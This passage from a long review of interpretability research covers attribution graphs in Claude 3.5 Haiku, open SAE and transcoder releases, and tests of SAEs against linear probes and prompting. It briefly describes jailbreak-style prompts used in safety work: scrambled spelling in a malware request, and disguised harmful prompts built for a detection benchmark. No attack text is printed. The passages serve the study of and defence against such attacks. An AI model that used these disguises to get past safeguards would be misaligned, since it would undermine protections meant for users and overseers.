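### Drawing and pruning the graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether each latent is active. The researchers could therefore calculate how much every active latent contributed to every later one:

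contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the sum of every route from one to the other, including routes through attention to a different token. The contributions to a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a latent for Texas receives 3 from a Dallas latent, 1 from a latent for US states and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 3.5, so it is active if its threshold is below 3.5.

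An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming arrows because the CLT does not account for them. Computing the graph takes one backward pass through the original model for each node that receives arrows, so the amount of computation rises with the number of active latents.

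The full graph is far too large to read. With 235 latents active on each token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active latents and could have more than 2 million arrows between them. Ameisen and colleagues pruned it by estimating how much each node influences the answer through all possible paths. They took the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and rescaled the contributions to each node so that they added up to one. If A is the table of these numbers, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ gives the three-step paths, and the total is:

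B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. They chose both thresholds by hand and called them arbitrary. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and a looser one left 236.

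Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers grouped latents that played the same role on a prompt. In another acronym example, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers put all three in one group.

The researchers did this grouping by hand. They tried to automate it by clustering latents, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Grouping is also the least objective step, since two people could group the same latents differently and so explain the same prompt differently. Lindsey and colleagues partly guarded against this by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions.

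### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

The graph contained both routes. Latents for Dallas contributed to latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" contributed to a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. This group and the Texas latents both contributed to latents that promote the answer "Austin". The Dallas latents also contributed to "Austin" directly.

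Those arrows describe the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their original strengths. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the latents that promote "Austin", but had little effect on the group for naming a capital. Haiku then answered with other states' capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

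They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California latents in the corresponding position. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the capital of California. They made similar swaps with other places. Some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention, possibly because their latents fitted less naturally into a calculation about states.

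Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers change a latent, they fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. Only the knock-on effects could have differed, which is why Lindsey and colleagues gave most weight to changes in Haiku's answers.

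The researchers could have guessed the mechanism in the Dallas example, but they were surprised by how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise each line and find a rhyme at the end, but when the first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Changing these latents at the line break changed the last word of the poem, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such latents in about half the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have had no latent for the planned word.

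### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of their method, which they found hard to quantify, and it depends on the prompts, which they didn't choose at random. They published the successful cases, and even in those they believed they had described only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

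In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically. For 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need testing.

They also made the same small change to the corrected substitute and the original model, then compared how the effects spread. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences compounded in later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and scored better on automated measures of interpretability, but the substitutes built from them matched the original model's response to these changes slightly less well.

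The penalty may partly explain why a CLT's graph can leave out a step. Suppose a model activates one concept in its first layer, which always activates a second concept in a later layer, which then affects the output. A faithful CLT needs two active latents, for a penalty of about 2λ when both are strong. But a single latent in the first layer can write to all the later layers, so it can reproduce the effects of both concepts for a penalty of about λ. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the graph leaves out the middle step.

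Ameisen and colleagues recognised a version of this risk in the Copenhagen example. With single-layer transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced one another over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this. The Texas step may have stayed in the graph because it wasn't redundant. "Austin" depends on both Texas and "capital", and a latent that responded to Dallas alone would respond whether or not the prompt asked for a capital.

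### What the team reused and what it had to build

The two papers have the same 27 authors. Their contribution statements have separate sections for method development, infrastructure, the interactive graph interface and the case studies, and another for support and leadership. In 2024, the pages for viewing latents were listed among many pieces of infrastructure, but a year later the interface had its own section.

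The methods paper lists eight core contributors: Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Turner, Brian Chen, Craig Citro and Joshua Batson. All except Gurnee had worked on the Sonnet paper, and five of those seven had both built software and run experiments for it, including Lindsey, the lead contributor to the study of Haiku.

Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly, the core contributors in 2024, co-wrote the March 2025 papers but were not core contributors to them. Jonathan Marcus, who wrote the shuffle, was not one either. One likely reason is that a different group could now do research with systems these three had built. Templeton and Conerly still worked on dictionary learning. In January 2025, Anthropic published a note on optimising it, which they wrote with Lindsey, Hoagy Cunningham, Basil Hosmer and Adam Jermyn. All six also co-wrote the March papers.

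The training system shared much of the 2024 design. It stored activations on disk, shuffled them token by token and split the latents across chips. The pages that show where each latent is active also resemble the earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results, but they suspected a partial shuffle would have worked as well as a full one. DeepMind's researchers had made the same guess about Gemma Scope.

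The new difficulty was moving data between the chips, which have to add up their partial reconstructions. For a CLT, they exchange reconstructions of every layer instead of the one layer a single-layer transcoder reconstructs, which multiplies the traffic by the number of layers while the arithmetic on each chip stays the same. Collecting the training data had a similar problem, because the system has to send many times as much data to storage, even though one run of the language model produces every layer's activations with no extra computation.

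Anthropic didn't use kernels like those Leo Gao had written at OpenAI, which skip the zeros. Ameisen and colleagues calculated that such kernels, with similar savings in communication, could in principle reduce a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers.

Even without them, CLTs did at least as well as single-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed far fewer latents. Switching to CLTs also improved the graphs more than any increase in size did. On one prompt, with 10 million latents in both designs, paths that avoided error nodes carried 61% of the influence from the prompt to the answer with a CLT, compared with 37% with single-layer transcoders. Adding latents also improved the graphs, but with diminishing returns.

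The interface was the other large piece of new work. The 2024 pages let a researcher study one latent at a time, but a graph has hundreds of latents whose connections matter. In the new interface, a researcher can click on a node to see its strongest connections and the passages where it is active, then group related nodes. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs not particularly useful on their own, and counted the interface among their most important advances over earlier work. This makes the interface one of the main research results, although a division of labour between researchers and engineers would class it as support.

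As in 2024, other teams at Anthropic had trained the models and maintained the cluster. This time, people at rival laboratories also helped. Gao and six of the ten people who wrote DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper commented on a draft. One of the six, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had worked on applying the JumpReLU function to SAEs and also discussed with Anthropic's team how to implement such SAEs.

### Where the graphs fail

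The most serious gap is attention. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after the word "Aunt". The graph attributed the answer "Sally" to the earlier appearance of "Sally" but didn't explain how the model found that token. The new method explained less of this behaviour than older ones, which researchers had already used to show that much simpler models find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it.

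The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered B because a latent for text following "(b)" was active, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three latents that seemed to mark the correct option. Interventions confirmed that these latents mattered, but much of the rest remained conjecture.

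Ameisen and colleagues proposed explaining attention through pairs of latents, one on the token that receives information and one on the token that supplies it. Each pair either raises or lowers the attention between the two tokens. If 235 latents are active on each token, there are about 55,000 pairs for a single link in one attention head, and a layer has many heads. The relevant behaviour may also be spread across several heads, so studying them one by one could mislead. They considered explaining attention one of the most important problems for future work, and suggested that training dictionaries on the attention layers might make it more manageable.

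Reconstruction error can make a behaviour impossible to trace. In one case, Haiku refused to write malware even though the user had scrambled the spelling and capitalisation of the request. The researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request as harmful, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The CLT had probably seen very little text like this in training. This is a problem for safety work, since people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

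A graph also leaves out inactive latents, even though their inactivity can explain the model's output. By default, latents that lead Haiku to say it can't answer a question are active, and latents for familiar people or topics suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer, a researcher must find out why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but first has to pick them out from tens of millions of other inactive latents. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with the same question about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they strengthened the latents for known answers, Haiku named a sport for Batkin too, most often chess. Finding latents by comparison works only if the researcher can think of a suitable one.

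Latents that are too specific add to the labour because someone has to regroup them for each new prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became more specific as the CLT grew.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that a trained person could sometimes spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking it by intervention could take longer. These times apply only to successful graphs. If the unsuccessful graphs took as long, a success rate of one in four would mean four to eight hours of expert time for each satisfying explanation. That is much quicker than starting a research project from scratch, as they pointed out, but far too slow for checking thousands of answers.

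Each graph also explains only one prompt. A CLT's weights are the same for every prompt, so a researcher could in principle read general rules from them, but many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together and so have no effect. Weighting each connection by how often its two latents are active together removes many of these, but it also hides cases where one latent keeps another inactive. The July 2025 paper on interference weights by Olah, Turner and Conerly studied this problem in a toy model.

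### What came after March 2025

Later work has made graphs easier to produce, but not faster for a person to read. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing them on open models, and researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. Gemma Scope 2 supplied ready-made multi-layer dictionaries, so other groups don't have to train their own.

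Anthropic's researchers also looked for something better than a transcoder. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues described an alternative in which each unit applies a linear transformation instead of writing along a fixed direction, and only a few units are active at a time. They presented the work as preliminary, with many incomplete results.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, another group (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on models that process images. They found that a few layers supplied most of what mattered in the final representation. Keeping only those layers' contributions largely preserved the models' performance, and removing them reduced it.

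In Anthropic's March papers, Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and thought it quite likely that they would later publish significantly different methods. They already expected that CLTs, the largest of which had been trained on 16 billion tokens, would not be the best long-term way to describe a model.

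## What could researchers outside these laboratories do, alone or with what was released?

A month before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) had already reported readable latents in two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Four of its five authors belonged to small organisations, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the fifth listed no institution.

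### What five people managed in 2023

They needed very little equipment. Each SAE trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a run took less than an hour on a single Nvidia A40 GPU. At 32-bit precision, 50 million vectors from the smaller model come to about 100 gigabytes:

50 million × 512 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 102 billion bytes

A group with 100 gigabytes of vectors can keep them all on one disk and doesn't need a distributed shuffle. Anthropic trained on at least 160 times as many vectors for *Towards Monosemanticity*. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the computing through EleutherAI, and OpenAI gave credits for the language models that scored the latents.

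To score each latent, GPT-4 explained it and GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict where the latent would be active. Latents scored much better on average than directions found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Heap and colleagues later found that automated scores can be nearly as high for Pythia models with random weights, so the scores are fairly weak evidence.

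Cunningham and colleagues also ran a causal test, which is stronger evidence. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the model on a copy of each sentence with a different name, then ran it on the original with a few latents set to the strengths they had in the copy. Moving the model's prediction towards the new name took fewer and smaller changes with latents than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

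They even traced a small circuit. They started from a last-layer latent that predicts a closing bracket and switched off latents in the previous layer one at a time to see which ones it depended on. Then they worked back through earlier layers. Anthropic used attribution graphs to address the same kind of question 18 months later.

The SAEs were much less accurate than later ones. When the researchers replaced the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.) The method also worked poorly on MLP neurons beyond the early layers, where so many latents died that there could be fewer left than neurons. Anthropic got a large working dictionary from MLP neurons with its much bigger dataset, but its model had only one layer.

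The group had some help from people at the laboratories. Jeffrey Wu and Henk Tillman, who later worked on OpenAI's SAEs, discussed the experiments with them, and Leo Gao and Anthropic's Adam Jermyn commented on drafts. Hoagy Cunningham then joined Anthropic, where he tested SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream instead of its neurons. His earlier paper had found that the method worked better on the residual stream, a result that may have been useful to Anthropic.

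### How far a university group could scale

A year later, a university group built a suite not much smaller than Gemma Scope. He and colleagues, twelve researchers mostly at Fudan University, trained two dictionaries at each of 128 sites in Llama 3.1 8B:

128 sites × (32,768 + 131,072) latents ≈ 21 million latents

Gemma Scope has just over 30 million latents. When the Fudan group replaced the activations at a middle layer of the base Llama model with a reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.162, which raised perplexity by about 18%. The loss rose by only 0.090 on the chat version, which wasn't used to train the SAEs. In a manual check, about 10% of the sampled latents had no readable pattern. The check covered only each latent's strongest activations, so it probably overstates how interpretable the dictionaries are.

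The table compares these projects with Google DeepMind's two releases.

| Project | Authors | Largest model | Widest dictionary | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 5 | 410 million parameters | a few thousand latents | under an hour on one A40 per run |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | 12 | 8 billion | 131,072 | one A100 is enough for an SAE |
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | 10 | 27 billion, at three layers | about 1 million | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, 20 pebibytes |
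| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | 6 | 27 billion, at every layer | about 1 million | about 110 petabytes |

The Fudan group had more authors than either DeepMind project, but it limited the number of runs. Llama Scope has one level of sparsity for each dictionary, while Gemma Scope usually has about five, so researchers using Gemma Scope can check whether a result depends on the sparsity level.

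The group also kept its dictionaries small enough for one GPU. The wider ones have about 1.1 billion parameters each. A dictionary for the same model with 16 million latents, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, would have about 137 billion. At 16 bits per number, the weights and optimizer state would need more than 800 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte A100s can hold. Training a dictionary that size takes many chips and code to split the SAE across them, both of which OpenAI had.

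Checking the code was difficult too. He and colleagues tried to reproduce the original form of OpenAI's TopK method, but its reconstructions were much worse than those of their own variant. They suspected a bug in their reproduction and left the problem for later. Anthropic regularly trained standard SAEs to catch this kind of mistake.

More recent work suggests that some of the engineering was necessary only because the usual training method needs so much data. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method without an encoder. A standard encoder computes every latent's strength in one pass, so a latent can look active just because its direction overlaps with another's. The new method adjusts the strengths over several steps, and a latent that accounts for part of the activation vector reduces the strengths of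 latents with overlapping directions. Directions for rare features get fewer updates in ordinary training, and the method also corrects for this.

The researchers, at the Astera Institute, three universities and research centres, and the start-up Goodfire, compared their dictionaries with Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. With 524,000 latents, their method detected a concept from a single latent as well as the Gemma Scope SAEs did, after training on about 6 million tokens instead of 8 billion. For this model, 6 million tokens produce about 55 gigabytes of activations, and 8 billion produce 74 terabytes.

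The comparison covers only one layer of a small model, but if the result carries over to larger models, a small group could train wide dictionaries without most of the storage and shuffling systems that the laboratories built. The method saves less compute than data because it processes each token in several steps.

### What the laboratories released

Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope because the cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting research outside industry. They also pointed out that most work on modern models had covered a single layer, often of a proprietary model, which made the work hard for others to build on.

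Google DeepMind stored about five times as much data for the second suite as for the first, and trained more than a trillion parameters. It believed the second suite was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The licence lets anyone use and adapt the dictionaries if they credit the source. But tracing circuits in the bigger models can take a lot of computation, so Google DeepMind suggested that users doing this might want dictionaries of 16,000 latents instead of 262,000.

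The second suite includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Researchers have filled some of the gap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B by someone identified only by the username mntss, and single-layer transcoders for four Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 H100 hours, which one person with a modest grant could afford.

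According to Anthropic's announcement, participants in its fellowship programme led the project to build software for drawing attribution graphs, together with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Their library lets other researchers start from a finished transcoder without writing the tracing code themselves.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in the Qwen 3 family with open transcoders of 163,840 latents. It uses a separate transcoder for each layer, since the method doesn't strictly need a cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic had found signs of planning in the rhymes of one commercial model. Open models of several sizes let researchers study how planning changes with size, and the paper reports that latent planning emerges as models get larger.

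OpenAI released less. It published its training code and its SAEs for GPT-2 small, which was already a very old model. The code and ideas probably mattered more than the SAEs. He et al. based Llama Scope on the TopK rule, and Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, used a version of Gao's OpenAI kernels for its multi-layer dictionaries.

Researchers could use Neuronpedia instead of building their own displays. Its *Gemma-3-12B* page gives access to the Gemma Scope 2 latents, and the site also offers steering, circuit tracing, exports and an API. Anyone with a web browser can use these tools, which do much of what the laboratories' own tools do.

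### How much people used the releases

Nobody has published a good count of users. The Gemma Scope 2 landing page on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the files, doesn't track downloads, and Google DeepMind keeps the dictionaries on separate pages anyway.

Google DeepMind gave three examples of research that the first Gemma Scope had enabled, on hallucination, finding secret knowledge in a model, and training safer models. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team co-wrote all three papers, so they are weak evidence of outside use.

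Two papers from 2026 show that researchers were still using released SAEs two years after the first release, though two papers are too few to show how common this was. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how further training on example answers changes a model. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the automatic labels for latents still fit when a text is reworded or put into another language or script. Its main experiments use Gemma 3 27B, and the researchers repeated the central ones on two smaller Gemma models and on Llama 3.1 8B with the Fudan group's SAEs. That comparison relies on two suites from unrelated teams, which would have been expensive to train for one paper.

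Outside researchers' most useful finding was probably the absorption that Chanin and colleagues identified in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Google DeepMind took the problem into account in its next suite, Gemma Scope 2, which it trained with a version of the Matryoshka method. This method also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. If the "starts with S" latent is in that first part and the "short" latent is not, the "starts with S" latent still has to activate on the word "short". DeepMind got other people to look for flaws by releasing the SAEs, though it might have found this one without help.

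*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* draws on four open collections covering eleven models, and its subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". Dictionary learning was originally meant to replace neurons with something easier to read, so if this is right, some of the transcoders' apparent success came from neurons that were already readable.

### What stayed closed

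Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude. Templeton and colleagues had found that most of Claude 3 Sonnet's latents did not duplicate neurons, but they studied residual-stream SAEs, not transcoders, so the two results don't contradict each other. An outsider would need Claude's activations to find out whether the difference comes from the method, the model or the way of measuring.

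Releasing the SAEs alone would not have solved this. An SAE takes the model's activations as input, and only someone who can run the model can produce them. People can use OpenAI's public viewer to read passages where a GPT-4 latent is active, but they can't try a new prompt, switch the latent off or retrain the dictionary. When He and colleagues compared Llama Scope with earlier projects, they had to write "proprietary" for the training data of both the Claude and GPT-4 SAEs, and for the number of latents per residual stream dimension.

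So some of the most important results are among the hardest for outsiders to check. Outsiders have to rely on the laboratories' own reports of how much of GPT-4's performance its SAE lost and how many concepts Claude's largest dictionary missed. Both results show weaknesses in the laboratories' own method, which makes them easier to believe. The successes are harder to judge because the laboratories chose which latents and graphs to show.

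Open dictionaries are also too small for some questions about rare concepts. If the relationship between concept frequency and dictionary size found in Claude 3 Sonnet also holds in Gemma, a dictionary of a million latents should contain concepts that appear about once in a million tokens but few that are much rarer. Anthropic's largest dictionary could contain concepts roughly twelve times as rare, and no open suite described here comes close to that.

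### Did free dictionaries widen the field or steer it?

The engineering can reasonably be treated as a public good, because one team paid for the computing and storage and any number of researchers can use the results without leaving less for anyone else. Zhengfu He and colleagues wanted their Llama Scope suite to reduce redundant training and give researchers a common language, and the work on labels used it in much that way. Claims that a method outperforms Gemma Scope SAEs are also easier to assess because everyone can test against the same dictionaries.

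But free tools also influence what people study. A student who wants a quick project can download an SAE, but may need months to build the tools for a less established method. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, used the 2024 Gemma Scope models in its teaching material, and Google DeepMind said the course would switch to the new suite. By then, the team had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, even as newcomers were learning the method from its tools.

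The releases probably also influenced which layers researchers studied. Vafaii and colleagues tested widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues had released a dictionary of 524,000 latents for only that layer of the model, so it was the natural place to compare widths. If many groups choose the same layer for this reason, the field could learn a lot about it and too readily assume that other layers are similar.

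No one can know what these researchers would have done without free dictionaries. Some might have worked on other methods, and others might have trained worse SAEs of their own. The evidence here seems to favour the public-good reading, because several groups used the dictionaries to expose faults in the method or to try to replace it. Neuronpedia became widely known through SAEs, but it doesn't depend entirely on them either. By mid-2026 the site also offered a tool for examining attention heads and was promoting a newer method called natural language autoencoders.

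## Did the dictionaries beat cheaper methods on practical tasks?

Many of the people who used the free dictionaries were studying dictionary learning itself. Researchers test whether the method is useful for anything else by trying it on a downstream task, which is a practical task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting dangerous requests. They can then compare SAEs with other methods for the same task.

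The usual low-compute alternative for detection is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activations on labelled examples and train a classifier that adds up the activations with learned weights. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe has 3,584 weights and an offset, while a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents has about 940 million parameters. However, the SAE trains without labels and supplies latents for thousands of concepts, whereas each probe detects only one.

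### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind. Seven of the eight authors had co-written the Gemma Scope paper, so they were unlikely to be trying to discredit SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as ambitious as recognising deception, SAEs should already help with simpler ones. They wanted a task that other people cared about, that they could score objectively, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

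They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make this harder, they added text designed to get round a model's safeguards to some harmful prompts, and included harmless prompts that looked harmful. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused.

The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. They then tested the probes on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from different collections and used different disguises.

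Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. If a few latents represented things like danger and violence, a probe restricted to those latents would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where it put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

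No single latent did as well as the linear probe. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but they transferred less well to unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

The SAEs might have done worse because of their training data. DeepMind had trained its original SAEs for the chat model on general text formatted as user messages, so they might have lacked latents for things that come up mainly in conversation. The team therefore trained SAEs on the chat model's own conversations, some from scratch and some by continuing to train existing SAEs. Both approaches helped, and in some cases the best single latent did nearly as well as the linear probe, but the probe still did better.

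The SAE latents did not capture some of the useful information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, it scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a retrained one. On familiar test prompts the drop was only about 0.002, so a team that checked its SAEs only on familiar data would have missed most of the problem.

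The test left SAEs almost no room to win, because the linear probe scored so well that even a perfect latent could have beaten it by only 0.001. Smith and colleagues had been prepared to count a close result in the SAEs' favour if it came from a different enough method, but SAEs fell short of that standard too. The experiment doesn't show how SAEs would compare on a task that is difficult for linear probes.

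### Was probing a fair test?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that DeepMind's experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well SAEs decompose a model. He saw no strong reason to expect such classifiers to generalise better. Even if an SAE were perfect, with a readable latent for every concept, he thought a probe on a few of its latents might generalise no better than a linear probe. He considered it fairer to let a person read the latents and exclude those that look irrelevant.

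Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that his view didn't depend on this experiment alone. He said several attempts at practical tasks had failed, researchers kept finding faults such as absorption, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses should not have been so hard to find. He would have been happy with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he took a clear gap to mean the SAE had not found the right concepts.

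Marks accepted many of these points but thought some of them counted against interpretability in general. If a method unrelated to interpretability does a job better, he reasoned, perhaps the job never needed interpretability. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers. He also granted that anyone who had expected SAEs to lead to a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts probably needed to change their mind substantially. He himself had thought of SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely connected to how the model works.

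Marks seems right that an accurate decomposition need not make a better classifier. But a lab deciding where to assign its engineers needs SAEs to be better at some task. DeepMind's team had looked for such a task, mostly without success, and gave SAE research a lower priority after these results.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

A single task could be unrepresentative, so a broader study is stronger evidence. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question for a probe to answer, such as whether a headline ran on a front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs for most of the results, and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B with the Fudan group's SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on this study, so it isn't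 a fully independent check on DeepMind's.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of classifier improved results. They chose whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. They called this the "quiver of arrows" approach because it treats each method as an arrow and measures what one more adds. It prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

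With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This didn't surprise the researchers, since a linear probe has little need of help when it has enough good examples. They expected SAEs to be more useful in four harder situations:

- **Little data:** they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Unbalanced data:** they made one answer as rare as 5% of the examples.
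- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Changed prompts:** they tested the probes on altered text, such as a translation.

SAEs gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of the conditions tested. Validation data would have been a poor guide when labels were wrong or prompts had changed, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. The SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression on the eight datasets with changed prompts.

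One of those eight tested whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Not all latents are this narrow, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded to the bridge in several languages, but a user can't tell from a latent's label whether it is narrow.

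The researchers also ran a test close to the one Marks considered fair, but with a language model judging instead of a person. On three of the datasets with changed prompts, Claude described the eight latents that a probe used, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the prompts, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of that loss.

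Anthropic had published a more favourable result in October 2024, when Trenton Bricken and others found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Bricken's team had used each latent's highest value across the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also improved the baseline, using a probe that learns which tokens to focus on, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparing SAEs with a weak baseline.

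They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The comparison covered only one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents.

### Steering compared with asking

The Golden Gate demonstration had suggested that SAEs could also be used to control what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of doing this on two Gemma 2 models. Its 500 concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept was supposed to have a matching latent. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

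A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that gets 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria has an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

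Telling the model to include the concept worked best, averaging 0.894. LoRA, a low-compute way to train a model further on examples, scored 0.615, and SAEs scored 0.165. Even a very crude method beat SAEs, scoring 0.239. It subtracts the model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, then steers along the difference. It needs 144 short examples for each concept.

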